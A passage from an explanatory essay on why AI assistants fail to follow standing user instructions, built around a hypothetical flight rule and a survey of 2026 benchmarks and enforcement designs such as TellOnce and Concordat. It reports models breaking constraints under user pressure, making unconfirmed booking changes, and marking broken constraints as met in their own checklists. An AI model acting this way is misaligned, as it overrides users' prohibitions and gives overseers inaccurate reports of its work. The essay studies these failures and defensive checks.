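Anthropic's phrase "should consider" also allows Claude to set an instruction aside. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. Under either approach, the model has to judge whether an old instruction still matches what the user wants.

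An assistant cannot safely assume that a user who says nothing still agrees with a rule. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how its author told a research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful writing in his field then began to appear as preprints and company reports, and for months the tool left it out. He had forgotten the rule, and he noticed the problem only because colleagues kept sending him papers the tool should have found. The tool would have scored full marks on a test of obedience, because it was doing what he had told it to do.

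Outdated notes can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes a study in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

### Why a prohibition is different from a taste

These results are weaker evidence about the flight rule than they seem, because none of the three tests centres on a user who has forbidden an action. The preferences in *BenchPreS* are all matters of style, *PersistBench* concentrates on facts and beliefs, and the examples in RPEval are mostly likes and dislikes. An assistant can reasonably drop a joking tone in a letter to a court, because the user would almost certainly agree, but few users who had said "never" would agree to an exception for the 7:15 flight.

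The scope of "Never book me a flight" is also fairly clear. It covers the user's flights and not a colleague's, so applying it to a colleague's flight is a mistake. That mistake is a reason to record whose trips the rule covers, but it does not justify breaking the rule for the user's own flights.

A model with a high misapplication rate won't necessarily apply the flight rule too often. A model can add emojis to any message without noticing anything special about the situation, and *BenchPreS* found that models misapplied markers and nicknames especially often. But to follow the flight rule, the assistant has to notice a departure time. The same assistant could therefore put jokes in a court letter and still break the flight rule by booking the 7:15.

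The fifth view is still right that the word "never" does not settle every case, such as when no later flight would arrive in time for a meeting. Needless reminders, like those GPT-5.2 gave in more than half of *TriggerBench*'s negative cases, do less harm than a wrong booking, but users may stop reading them.

### Apply the rule, ignore it, or ask

Suppose the 7:15 costs $180, a 9:40 flight costs $250, and both arrive in time. The assistant can apply the rule and book the 9:40, or ignore it and book the 7:15. It can also show both flights and ask, which does not break a rule against booking the 7:15.

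The best choice depends on *q*, the chance that the user would accept the early flight to save $70. If the assistant applies the rule, a user who would have accepted the 7:15 loses $70, so the expected cost is 70*q*. Suppose an unwanted early flight costs the user $150 in change fees and lost sleep, after subtracting the $70 saved on the fare. The expected cost of ignoring the rule is then 150(1 − *q*). Suppose also that answering a question takes $5 worth of the user's time.

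The reasoning behind RP-Reasoner can help estimate *q*. Suppose the user would accept an early flight on 10% of trips, and a user who remembers the rule would mention the exception on 70% of those trips. If a user who remembers the rule doesn't mention an exception, *q* falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.90), or about 3%. If the user has forgotten the rule, they wouldn't think to mention an exception, so *q* stays at 10%.

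| Situation | *q* | Apply | Ignore | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user remembers the rule and mentions no exception | 3% | $2 | $146 | $5 |
| The user has forgotten the rule | 10% | $7 | $135 | $5 |
| The user says "an early start is fine this time" | 99% | $69 | $2 | $5 |

With these invented figures, the assistant should apply the rule when *q* is below about 7%, ignore it when *q* is above about 97%, and otherwise ask. A bigger price difference makes asking worthwhile at a lower *q*. If the 9:40 cost $600, applying the rule would have an expected cost of about $13 even when *q* is 3%, so the assistant should ask.

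If no flight after 9 a.m. arrives in time, the assistant should ask whether the user would rather leave early or fly on Monday evening. For the colleague's trip, it can ignore the rule without asking. If it asks about the 7:15 but gets no reply before the fares expire, it should book the 9:40, because at 10% the expected cost of a needlessly expensive ticket is $7, compared with $135 for a forbidden flight.

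## Is the instruction lost or ignored? Tests that separate recall from action

All five views can explain the same 7:15 booking, so the booking alone can't show which is right. A first test is to ask the assistant instead, "Have I told you anything about early flights?" If the rule was lost, the assistant could not answer. On the other four views, it could answer but would still book the 7:15 when asked to book a flight.

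### One instruction, two copies of the conversation

Researchers test both recall and action on the same instruction because neither test alone explains a failure. If they tested recall on one set of instructions and action on another, a gap between the scores might only mean that the second set was harder.

Researchers also have to keep the two tests apart. Asking about early flights first would put the rule right above the Denver request and remind the assistant of it. If the task came first, the list of departure times might help the assistant recall the rule. To avoid both problems, researchers make two identical copies of the conversation or the memory store, then ask the recall question in one and give the task in the other.

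Each instruction then has one of four outcomes:

| | Books a flight after 9 a.m. | Books the 7:15 |
|---|---|---|
| States the rule when asked | Recalled and followed | Recalled but not followed |
| Cannot state the rule | Followed but not recalled | Neither recalled nor followed |

The recall-compliance gap is the share of instructions that the assistant recalls but does not follow. If an instruction is lost, the assistant should neither recall it nor follow it. The assistant can also follow an instruction by luck, whether or not it recalls it.

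A model can follow a rule it fails to recall, and not only by luck. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to avoid certain ingredients. Its compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while its score for stating the rules fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Those rules came from training and not from a user's note, but the result shows that a recall test can miss a rule that governs behaviour.

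### A thousand preferences, stated and implied

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, gave paired tests for 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 invented users. They wrote each preference into the user's history at three strengths. For a pollen allergy, the versions were:

- explicit: the user says that pollen gives them hay fever every spring
- incidental: the user wants help with an email that mentions sneezing and suggests meeting at a tea house instead of the park
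- inferential: the user describes watery eyes on windy days with blossoms and asks for tablets that won't make them sleepy

The recall question was "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The task was to suggest a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. Without any history, the models answered fewer than 3% of the recall questions correctly, so guessing hardly affects the results.

The study covered 16 systems. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) received a user's whole history, about 80 short conversations, in one prompt. The other 12 systems took in the conversations one at a time, searched what they had stored, and answered each test in a new session. All 12 used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested with the whole history.

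The main measure is the utilisation rate, the share of recalled preferences that the system also acted on:

utilisation rate = *N*<sub>recalled and acted on</sub> / *N*<sub>recalled</sub>

The memory system Mem0, for instance, recalled 977 of the 1,000 explicit preferences and acted on 704 of those, so its utilisation rate was 704 / 977 = 72%. It recalled the other 273 but did not act on them, so its recall-compliance gap, which is measured against all 1,000 preferences, was 273 / 1,000 = 27%.

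| Strength | Claude Sonnet 4.6: recalled | Of those, acted on | Gemini 3.1 Flash: recalled | Of those, acted on | Mem0: recalled | Of those, acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 99% | 82% | 100% | 72% | 98% | 72% |
| Incidental | 49% | 51% | 56% | 47% | 31% | 46% |
| Inferential | 80% | 62% | 81% | 52% | 52% | 46% |

Averaged over the three strengths, even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on only about two thirds of what it recalled. For explicit statements like the flight rule, though, its rate was about 82%. The average therefore understates how often the stronger models, at least, act on the standing instructions they recall.

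GPT-4o-mini's average utilisation rate was 16.3% with the full history in its prompt and 54.6% with Mem0, which gives it a few short facts instead. This is consistent with the evidence that long prompts weaken an instruction. However, the two rates cover different sets of preferences, because Mem0 also recalled many that GPT-4o-mini could not find in the full history.

The incidental preferences support the view that instructions are lost. Mem0 failed to recall 69% of them, so it had nothing to act on in most cases. If a user mentions in a draft email that early flights make them ill, the assistant will probably not remember it. But Claude also failed to recall half of these preferences, even though every email was in its prompt. It apparently did not connect a remark about sneezing with a question about allergies.

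Feng and colleagues report that health preferences had the lowest utilisation rate (the share of recalled preferences that a model acted on), which is true on average and for the older models but not for Claude, the best model. A low rate for health would be worrying because ignoring an allergy can do real harm. GPT-4o acted on 15.5% of the health preferences it recalled, compared with 32% overall. Claude acted on 71.3%, marginally its highest rate for any of the five kinds of preference. Mem0 did worst on emotional matters, at 37.9%.

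All of these figures depend on what counts as acting. GPT-5 compared each answer with one that the same model wrote without any memory, and passed the first if it took the preference into account in a way the other did not. This test can fail an answer that obeys an instruction, and might pass one that breaks it. If the cheapest flight to Denver leaves at 11, the assistant would book it with or without the flight rule, so GPT-5 would see no difference and record a failure. An assistant that booked the 7:15 and added "I know you dislike early starts" might pass.

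Some failures may also be reasonable choices. For example, one user who enjoys virtual-reality games asks how to spend $600 on a gaming setup for a small flat. Recommending a better screen counts as a failure, but on the fifth view it may be good advice.

### Recalled for the question, missing for the task

A preference can pass the recall test and fail the action test even if the first view is correct. The recall test shows that the system has the preference, but a search can find the flight rule for a question about early flights and still miss it for the Denver request.

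Feng and colleagues took all 722 cases in which Mem0 had recalled a preference but not acted on it, and gave GPT-4o-mini the same tasks again. First they put the original conversation in the prompt. If that fixed the answer, they attributed the failure to the search. If it did not, they stated the preference in one plain sentence. They counted the case as a comprehension failure if the sentence fixed the answer and as an application failure if it did not.

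| Kind of failure | Explicit (273 cases) | Incidental (168 cases) | Inferential (281 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 49% | 11% | 25% | 31% |
| Comprehension | 35% | 70% | 61% | 53% |
| Application | 16% | 19% | 14% | 16% |

For explicit preferences, the first view explains nearly half of the failures that seemed to count against it. The comprehension failures fit the second view better, because the model had the user's own words but did not treat them as relevant to the task. The application failures are the most likely to fit the third and fourth views. They occurred with about 45 (5%) of the 977 explicit preferences that Mem0 recalled.

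The figure for ordinary use is probably higher than 5%. Stating the preference in a plain sentence beside the task makes it available to the assistant, but also draws attention to it, much as a reminder would. An assistant that followed the preference only because of this emphasis might well have followed something else in a normal prompt instead.

Search failures account for an even larger share of errors when the request looks nothing like the note. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 125 tasks. In one, a user with a tree-nut allergy asks for a recipe for macarons, which contain almond flour. The user states the fact in one session, and the tests come 38 sessions later. GPT-5-mini wrote the answers for six memory systems.

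The systems recalled between 76% and 100% of the facts when asked directly, but applied at most 14.4% when given the task. A plain search of the raw conversations did about as well, at 16%. Li and colleagues also checked the prompts and found that the search had delivered the needed fact for only 0.8% to 12% of the tasks. When they placed the fact in the prompt, GPT-5-mini applied it 84% of the time. A paired test alone would put most of these cases in the "recalled but not followed" cell and suggest that the model had ignored the user, even though the fact was usually missing from the prompt.

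More searching did little to help. One system that could search and read for up to fifteen steps applied no more than 7.2% of the facts. In another task, a cat owner asks about lilies for the dinner table. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, but a search for dangers connected with lilies will not find a note about a cat. The system would first have to link lilies to cats and then check whether the user has one.

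Removing the search did help. GPT-5-mini updated a file of up to 200 lines about the user after every session and received it with every request, which raised correct answers to 68.8%.

These tasks are harder for a search than the Denver request. The researchers discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the request looked too similar. A note about flights and a request to reach Denver at least share the subject of travel. GPT-5-mini judged its own answers, and the benchmark does not penalize needless warnings, but neither problem could produce a difference as large as the one between 84% and 16%.

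A paired test of an assistant with a searchable memory therefore also needs to record whether the note was in the prompt when the assistant chose the flight. Without that information, the top right cell mixes cases that fit the first view with cases that fit the others.

### Rules that never leave the conversation

Searching can't be the problem if the user gives the rule and the task in the same short conversation. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models this way with a benchmark called StateTrack-Bench. Each conversation begins with a lasting rule, continues with related questions that don't mention it, and then tests the model at one of five points between the third and twelfth turns. GPT-5.4 was told never to recommend a product that costs more than $50, a rule much like the flight rule, and later recommended headphones for $349.

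Each model took 125 tests. DeepSeek-v4-Flash passed all of them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 62.4%. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus passed between 90.4% and 98.4%.

In what they call a forked audit, the researchers returned to a copy of the conversation from just before each failed answer and asked the model to list its active instructions. The model could still state the rule in 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%). Since these were short conversations with the rule in the prompt, the result is evidence against the first view, but it needs several qualifications.

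The 88.6% is a share of the 79 failures. As a share of all 875 tests, the recall-compliance gap was 8%. One weak model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 47 of the failures. Without it, the models could still state the rule in 27 of 32 failures (84.4%), but the gap falls to 3.6% of tests.

An answer could also fail without breaking the rule, because to pass it had to both follow the rule and deal properly with the user's latest request. Zhu and Yuan scored these two requirements separately in a smaller audit of 70 answers, and 17 of the 30 failed answers had followed the rule. If the main results contain a similar mixture, many of the 79 failures came from models that remembered the rule and followed it but handled the latest request poorly.

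The smaller audit also asked for the rule every time, not just after failures, so it fills all four cells of the table:

| | Followed the rule | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the rule | 47 | 3 |
| Did not state the rule | 10 | 10 |

Here the models could state only 3 of the 13 rules they broke, nearly the reverse of the main result. Claude and Gemini account for 19 of the 20 answers in the bottom row, although both could usually state the rule in the main audit. In one case the paper describes, Claude followed a rule about ending with a word count, then refused to say what the rule was. Models may treat such a question as an attempt to extract hidden instructions. A model that fails a recall test may therefore still have the rule but refuse to state it.

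The paper also has two smaller problems. GPT-5.4 was both the main judge and one of the models tested, though two other judges produced the same ranking on a sample of 200 answers. The paper also gives GPT-5.4-mini an overall score of 98.4%, but the model's scores for the five kinds of rule average 89%.

A follow-up with longer conversations is more convincing. It left out Gemini, tested both recall and action every time, and used simple programs to check compliance with rules about numbers, formats and conditions. At the fiftieth turn, the six remaining models broke the rule in 7 of 72 tests and could state it in all seven. In five of the seven failures, the rule required the model to count something in its own answer, which is harder than anything the flight rule requires. Models are poor at such counting even when nothing distracts them, so those five failures may reflect a lack of skill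 more than a lack of attention.

Zhu and Yuan also restated the rule after the failures in the main test. This fully restored compliance in 53% of cases for Gemini and 67% to 100% for the other models. The reminder might work because the model had overlooked the rule (the second view) or because a new instruction carries more weight than an old one (the third). Overlooking the rule is a less likely explanation for the failures that continued after the reminder.

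### When the user keeps asking for more

The low fare in the Denver request is a reason to break the rule. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) studied that kind of conflict with DriftBench, a benchmark of 38 research briefs. Each brief has five to eight hard constraints, such as a limit on resources, and a list of forbidden moves. The model writes a research proposal, and over six turns the user presses for changes such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component".

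After each of the first five turns, the models were asked in a separate copy of the conversation to restate the brief, and they did so almost perfectly. This showed that they could still read and repeat the constraints while their proposals departed from them. It was hardly a test of memory, because the brief stayed in the prompt throughout and even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the context window.

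Kruthof calls the main measure the "knows-but-violates" rate. It is the share of conversations in which the model restated the brief with at least 80% accuracy and the judge found that the final proposal did not fully respect every hard constraint. Two judges scored the same proposals:

| Model | Rate with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate with GPT-5.4 as judge | Share of constraints not met |
|---|---|---|---|
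| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

Four of the seven models failed in more than half of the conversations when Opus was the judge, and six did when GPT-5.4 was the judge. GPT-5.4 did best under both judges, but the worst model differed.

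"Violates" overstates most of these cases. A conversation fails if even one constraint is stretched, and 91% of the failures Opus found were stretches rather than clear violations. Opus also judged each constraint separately, and most models met more than 90% of them (last column). Human raters were stricter than Opus about clear violations, finding at least one in 36.6% of the pressured conversations they read and in 7.7% of the proposals that models wrote in a single turn.

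The effect of pressure depends much less on the judge. On a scale from 0 to 4, proposals from pressured conversations scored 0.32 points lower than single-turn proposals with Opus as the judge, and 0.34 lower with GPT-5.4. They also scored about a third of a point lower than proposals from equally long conversations in which the user wrote only "Continue", so the drop came mostly from what the user asked for, not the number of turns.

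This favours the third view over the second, and two further results also support the third. In some conversations, Kruthof had the model review the brief after the second and fourth turns. If the model had merely stopped considering the constraints, this should have corrected the problem. The review lowered the rate for Qwen3-235B from 55.4% to 36.0%, but barely changed it for Llama (93.4% to 92.1%) or Flash-Lite (76.3% to 72.4%), and did not change it for Gemini Pro.

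The models also had to end with a checklist of the constraints. In the five commercial models' final proposals, Opus found 282 constraints that had been broken or stretched. Between 72% and 81% of these appeared in the model's own checklist, depending on how strictly Kruthof matched the wording. The models marked nearly all of them as met and flagged none as broken. This is like the assistant writing "leaves after 9 a.m.: yes" beside the 7:15. A model that writes out a constraint has clearly recalled it, though perhaps only after choosing its proposal.

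The fifth view could explain part of this. A user who asks for one more component may accept a slightly larger budget, and a good human assistant might exceed the limit too. But a good assistant would mention it, and the models openly proposed changing a constraint in only 2 of the 282 cases. The fourth view is also possible, since a model that treats constraints as preferences would give them up under pressure. DriftBench never varies how much the user stands to gain, so it can't distinguish the fourth view from the third.

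### Why failures to use a note can look rare

These results seem to conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, who found that GPT-5-mini retrieved a note but failed to use it on only 4% to 8% of questions. But their questions named the fact needed to answer them, as a recall test does, whereas with the Denver request the assistant has to work out that a departure time matters.

The low figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a model ignores a rule. GPT-5-mini failed 16% of the tasks in *Keep It InMind* when the decisive fact was in its prompt, and 31% when the fact had to be kept in a 200-line file with everything else about the user. Some of the failures in the second case must have happened because the fact was no longer in the file.

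Weaker models do much worse. *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026) used a benchmark in which the user states a preference, talks about other things for ten turns, and then makes a request that the preference applies to. GPT-4o-mini followed the preference in 3.3% of cases when it had the whole conversation in its prompt, compared with 1.4% when it had no history.

They also compared seven memory systems, including their own, and counted a preference as available if at least 40% of its main words appeared in the text that the system supplied. The systems followed 32% to 64% of available preferences, so even the best one failed on more than a third. For every system, availability raised the rate by at least 21 percentage points, which suggests that delivery is part of the problem, as the first view holds. The word count is a rough measure, because a prompt can contain 40% of a preference's main words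 without conveying its meaning.

Similarly, six models tested as coding agents in *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) met only 55% of the checks, even with every rule in full view.

The same assistant can fail to recall a preference and fail to act on one it has recalled. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users over 99 sessions each, with personalities taken from television comedies. The users cared about how the assistant treated them, for instance whether it asked before sending a message. Three systems that search their memory chose the right behaviour no more often than an assistant with no memory, mainly because they rarely found the relevant preference. Even when the right preference was available, the assistants had trouble overriding their default behaviour. These users never stated a rule and only reacted to what the assistant did. An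 explicit instruction such as "Never book me a flight that leaves before 9 a.m." should be easier to store and find, but the assistant would still have to override its default of booking the cheapest flight.

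## Can the model be relied on to apply the instruction, or must something else check?

An assistant can have the flight rule in its prompt and still book the cheapest flight. Developers can try to prevent this by presenting the rule more clearly, storing it with a description of when it applies, or adding software that checks the booking. The first two leave the decision to the model, while a separate check can stop the booking even if the model doesn't follow the rule.

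Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Better at Working With You*, compared several ways of using corrections from real work. They collected 32 long transcripts from about two months of one AI researcher's work with coding agents, and found 142 cases in which the researcher had corrected the agent. From these they made 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its debugging files before it stopped. The task descriptions left out the researcher's preferences. Six models did the tasks under five conditions:

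| What the agent had | Checks passed | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% | – |
| Up to five memories found by Mem0 | 42.5% | 16% |
| All 29 rules in the prompt | 55.0% | 34% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% | 33% |
| Rules with a defined scope and an automatic check | 70.1% | 56% |

The last column compares each result with the 68.4% of checks that failed when the agent had no rules.

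Putting every rule in the prompt worked better than searching for a few memories, but 45% of the checks still failed. Removing the irrelevant rules made no difference, so competition from other rules explains little of the failure. Zhou and colleagues report that agents often acknowledged a rule, or even repeated it in their plan, and then abandoned it while working on the task. Reminders and separate lists of instructions, like the one that preserved rules through compaction, help when a rule is missing or far away, but these agents broke rules that were already in the prompt.

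The comparison favours the automatic checks in one respect. An agent that failed a check could try again up to three times, while agents in the other conditions got no such feedback. The tasks also came from a single person, and Zhou and colleagues kept only preferences that had come up at least twice, so ordinary instructions may be easier to follow.

Even with checks, about 30% of the tests failed. A run ended after the third unsuccessful retry, whether or not the agent had fixed the problem. A check can also miss a violation or fail to start.

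### Storing the moment to act

A stored instruction can name the situation in which it applies, much as an if-then plan does for a person. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* tests this idea with a system called Pro-Memory, which keeps a record of each thing the user wants done later:

*m* = ⟨id, *g*, *c*, *ω*, *P*⟩

Here *id* identifies the record, *g* is the goal, *c* is the condition for acting (if the user gave one), *ω* is either "once" or "recurring", and *P* lists the messages that support the record. For the flight rule, the goal would be to avoid departures before 9 a.m., the condition would be that the assistant is choosing a flight, and *ω* would be "recurring".

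When something new happens, a language model selects up to eight records that might matter and rereads the messages linked to them. It then decides whether to act, look further or wait. It looks further if it lacks a fact it can get from a permitted source, such as a clock or an inbox. With the Denver request, it could look up departure times before deciding whether the rule mattered. Pro-Memory removes a one-off record once the agent has acted on it, but keeps a recurring one until the user withdraws it.

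The researchers tested Pro-Memory on PM-Bench, the simulated week of 80 steps. The table compares Pro-Memory with plain retrieval. A hit is a task the model carried out on time.

| Model | Hits with retrieval | Hits with Pro-Memory | False alarms with retrieval | False alarms with Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 70% | 17 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 64% | 60 | 6 |
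| GPT-4o | 49% | 59% | 29 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54% | 69% | 18 | 8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 51% | 58% | 25 | 4 |

Hits rose by 7 to 15 percentage points, while total false alarms fell from 149 to 31. Most ways of getting a model to apply old instructions more reliably also make it apply them when it shouldn't, so it is encouraging that misses and false alarms both fell.

In one case, the user planned to call an insurance desk at a set time and later cancelled the plan. Pro-Memory waited, and removed its record of the call when the user cancelled. Two other memory systems proposed the call too early because related events triggered the proposal, and one of them proposed it again after the cancellation.

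Plain retrieval is a weak competitor, though. A system in which a second model watches the agent and sends it reminders came much closer to Pro-Memory. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed tasks and false alarms, averaged 69% across the five models, compared with 73% for Pro-Memory. With the two Claude models, Pro-Memory had also learned from its scores on earlier days of the simulation, feedback the other systems did not receive. In repeated runs without this feedback, Pro-Memory led the best competitor on PM-Bench by an average of only 1.9 points.

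The links to the user's original messages seem to help. When the researchers replaced the linked messages with the most recent ones, Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 score fell by 8.5 points and its false alarms more than doubled. Deleting pending records after each event lowered the score by only about 2 points, perhaps because earlier events were still in the agent's conversation. They would not be there for a record that has to last from March to June.

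In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) gave more of the work to ordinary code. Their records contain a trigger, an action and a status. Code compares times, removes finished tasks and decides which records the model sees, so the model only has to interpret language. On PM-Bench, this raised DeepSeek-Chat's F1 score from 67.7% to 82.9%. Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a personal device, improved from 4.2% to 66.2%.

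Zhao and Wu describe 65.1% as the best earlier result, but that figure is the average of eight models, and GPT-5.4 alone scored 79.1%. Their method therefore helps a small model a great deal, but they haven't shown that it beats the strongest models by much. Gemma-E2B also missed 78% of the tasks that depended on a change of plan, which is a serious weakness if users revise or withdraw their instructions.

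Groff (2026), in *Memory That Looks Forward*, uses similar records to improve the search for a note. A ledger lists the user's open commitments, each with a date or a trigger and links to related notes. When a trigger matches the current situation, the linked notes move up in the search results:

score = similarity × (1 + 0.3*b*)

Here *b* is 1 if the trigger matches and the commitment is still open, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the Denver request has a similarity of 0.40 to the flight rule and 0.50 to a note about the user's sister in Denver. If *b* is 1, the flight rule scores 0.40 × 1.3 = 0.52 and ranks above the note. If its similarity were only 0.35, it would score 0.46 and stay below the note.

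Groff tested the search on invented dialogues, without asking a model to act on the results. In 22 tasks where the request was unlike the earlier remark, an ordinary search never placed the remark among the top five results, and the boosted search did so in 21. In 74 easier tasks, the share with the remark in the top five rose from 55% to 100%. The boost did not move any of the 53 commitments that the user had already dealt with into the top five.

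Groff filled the ledger from the answer key, so these results apply to a perfect ledger. The software that matches triggers by keyword and date also recognised only 13 of 16 reworded ones. If it looked for the word "flight", it would miss the Denver request.

Groff's dialogues also suggest that hard searches are less common than some benchmarks imply. When a language model wrote the scenarios without checking how similar the remark and the request were, only 17% to 29% were hard for an ordinary search. *Keep It InMind*, by contrast, left out tasks where the two were similar. Better searching should therefore help with a minority of requests, and the model still has to follow the instructions that the search finds.

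### From a correction to a check

TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues developed, does not leave that last step to the model. It turns a user's corrections into rules that software can enforce. Suppose the user complains that the agent has left another log file behind, after agreeing to clean such files up. TellOnce handles the complaint in five steps:

1. **Correction.** A language model reads each message from the user and looks for a lasting preference or a complaint about a repeated mistake. It links the complaint to what the agent did.
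2. **Rule and scope.** The model writes a short rule, "clean log files when a sub-project concludes", and a condition for applying it. This one applies when the agent runs a command that creates a log file.
3. **Comparison with older rules.** If the rule repeats an old one, TellOnce adds the complaint as further evidence. It can also refine the old rule, replace one that the user has contradicted, or split a complaint that contains several rules.
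4. **Validated check.** The model writes a small program that detects violations. TellOnce tries the program on sample cases and on a replay of the original incident, and rejects it if it fails.
5. **Revision.** In later sessions, the program runs when the agent attempts a relevant action. If it finds a violation, it blocks the action and sends the agent the rule and the offending text, so that the agent can correct its work.

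The October revision of the paper tests the early steps separately, using 192 instructions based on real corrections. Of these, 120 should have become lasting rules, 48 applied only to the current task, and 24 did not make clear when they applied. Gemma 4 31B accepted 113 of the 120 lasting instructions and none of the other 72. Two judges agreed that it had preserved the intended behaviour, scope and condition in 105 cases. The other 15 lasting instructions, one in eight, were therefore lost or possibly distorted before any check existed.

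Zhou and colleagues tested the whole system across sessions with simulated users, who corrected the agents during one set of tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The June version of this test used four Claude and GPT models. On programming tasks from the ClawArena benchmark, agents without memory broke the user's preference every time. Agents with TellOnce broke it in 37.6% of cases in familiar scenarios and 2.0% in unfamiliar ones.

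The comparison with no memory exaggerates what the checks add. In familiar scenarios, the user had to make 51 corrections per 100 rounds with Mem0 and 37 with TellOnce. In unfamiliar scenarios, the figures were 31 and 2. Unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to make rules work better, so those scenarios probably tested preferences that were easier to check.

TellOnce did much worse on tasks from MemoryArena, which depend more on remembering earlier work. Agents still broke a constraint in 60.5% of familiar tasks and 97.0% of unfamiliar ones. Zhou and colleagues think most of the unfamiliar tasks involved constraints that no learned rule covered. Strict enforcement can't apply an instruction that the user never gave or the system never stored.

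### Withholding the booking tool

Software can also prevent a forbidden action by withholding the tool it requires. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) tested this with 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. An ordinary agent has this rule in its prompt and all its tools from the start. An agent running on Concordat starts with only lookup tools, and has the tools for changing bookings only while the customer's latest message contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah".

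Without Concordat, Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the rule in all 50 tasks when the simulated customers were cooperative. Sikaroudi then made the customers resist the first request for confirmation, with replies such as "just do it and stop asking", but say yes if the agent asked again.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Ordinary | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
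| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The zeros follow from the design, because the search for "yes" that unlocks the tools is also the test for a violation. The ordinary agents' results are more informative. Impatient customers led Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent model with the rule in its prompt, to break it in almost a quarter of runs. A trial with only polite users would have suggested that the model needed no check.

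Withholding the tools did not clearly reduce success, since the differences in the last column could be due to chance. When Haiku failed a task that the ordinary agent completed, it had usually given up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added instructions to keep asking politely. After this change, GPT-4.1 transferred fewer customers with Concordat than without it, but nobody tested the same model both with and without the new instructions.

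The benchmark's own scoring missed most of the violations. In the first set of Haiku runs under pressure, the ordinary agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks and still received full marks for 8 of them, because the final booking was correct.

Looking for the word "yes" is a crude test of consent, because it would unlock the tools after "yes, but not that one". Sikaroudi recommends something like a confirmation button for real use. But confirmation alone would not enforce the flight rule. A user who approves "the cheapest flight on Tuesday" may not notice that it leaves at 7:15, so the software also has to check the time.

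### The flight rule as a record

Combining these designs, a system could store the flight rule like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | "Never book me a flight that leaves before 9 a.m.", from the March session |
| Condition | The assistant is about to book a flight |
| Scope | Journeys the user takes, judged by the local departure time of the first leg |
| Exception | The user approves a particular flight after seeing its departure time |
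| Check | Compare the departure time in the booking with 9:00 |
| If the check fails | Block the booking and tell the model why |
| Expiry | None, but ask once a year whether the user still wants the rule |

Once the user has confirmed that only the first leg counts, the check is simple:

block = (the user is travelling) and (the first leg leaves before 9:00) and (the user has not approved this flight)

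In June, the user asks for the cheapest way to reach the Tuesday meeting in Denver. Suppose the search for notes misses the rule. The assistant finds the same two flights as before, the 7:15 for $180 and the 9:40 for $250, and tries to book the cheaper one. The booking tool rejects the booking because 7:15 is before 9:00, and returns the rule to the model. The assistant books the 9:40 and tells the user that it passed over an earlier flight that cost $70 less.

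If the trip is for a colleague, the first condition is false and the tool allows the 7:15 flight. If only early flights arrive in time, the tool blocks them all and the assistant has to ask the user. If the user then agrees to a 6:50 departure, the system records an exception for that flight and leaves the rule unchanged. If the user withdraws the rule, the system deletes both the check and the record.

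The check works here even though the search failed, because it runs whenever the assistant tries to book, however the request is worded. In the earlier invented example, the system stored the rule 95% of the time, and the assistant broke it in about 42% of bookings. If a check caught 95% of the early flights whenever the rule was in the store, the assistant would break the rule in about 4.5% of bookings. More than half of those violations would happen because the system had never stored the rule.

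### Instructions that software cannot check

A departure time is unusually easy to check because it only requires comparing two numbers. That comparison would not be enough for an instruction like "don't book me anything stressful".

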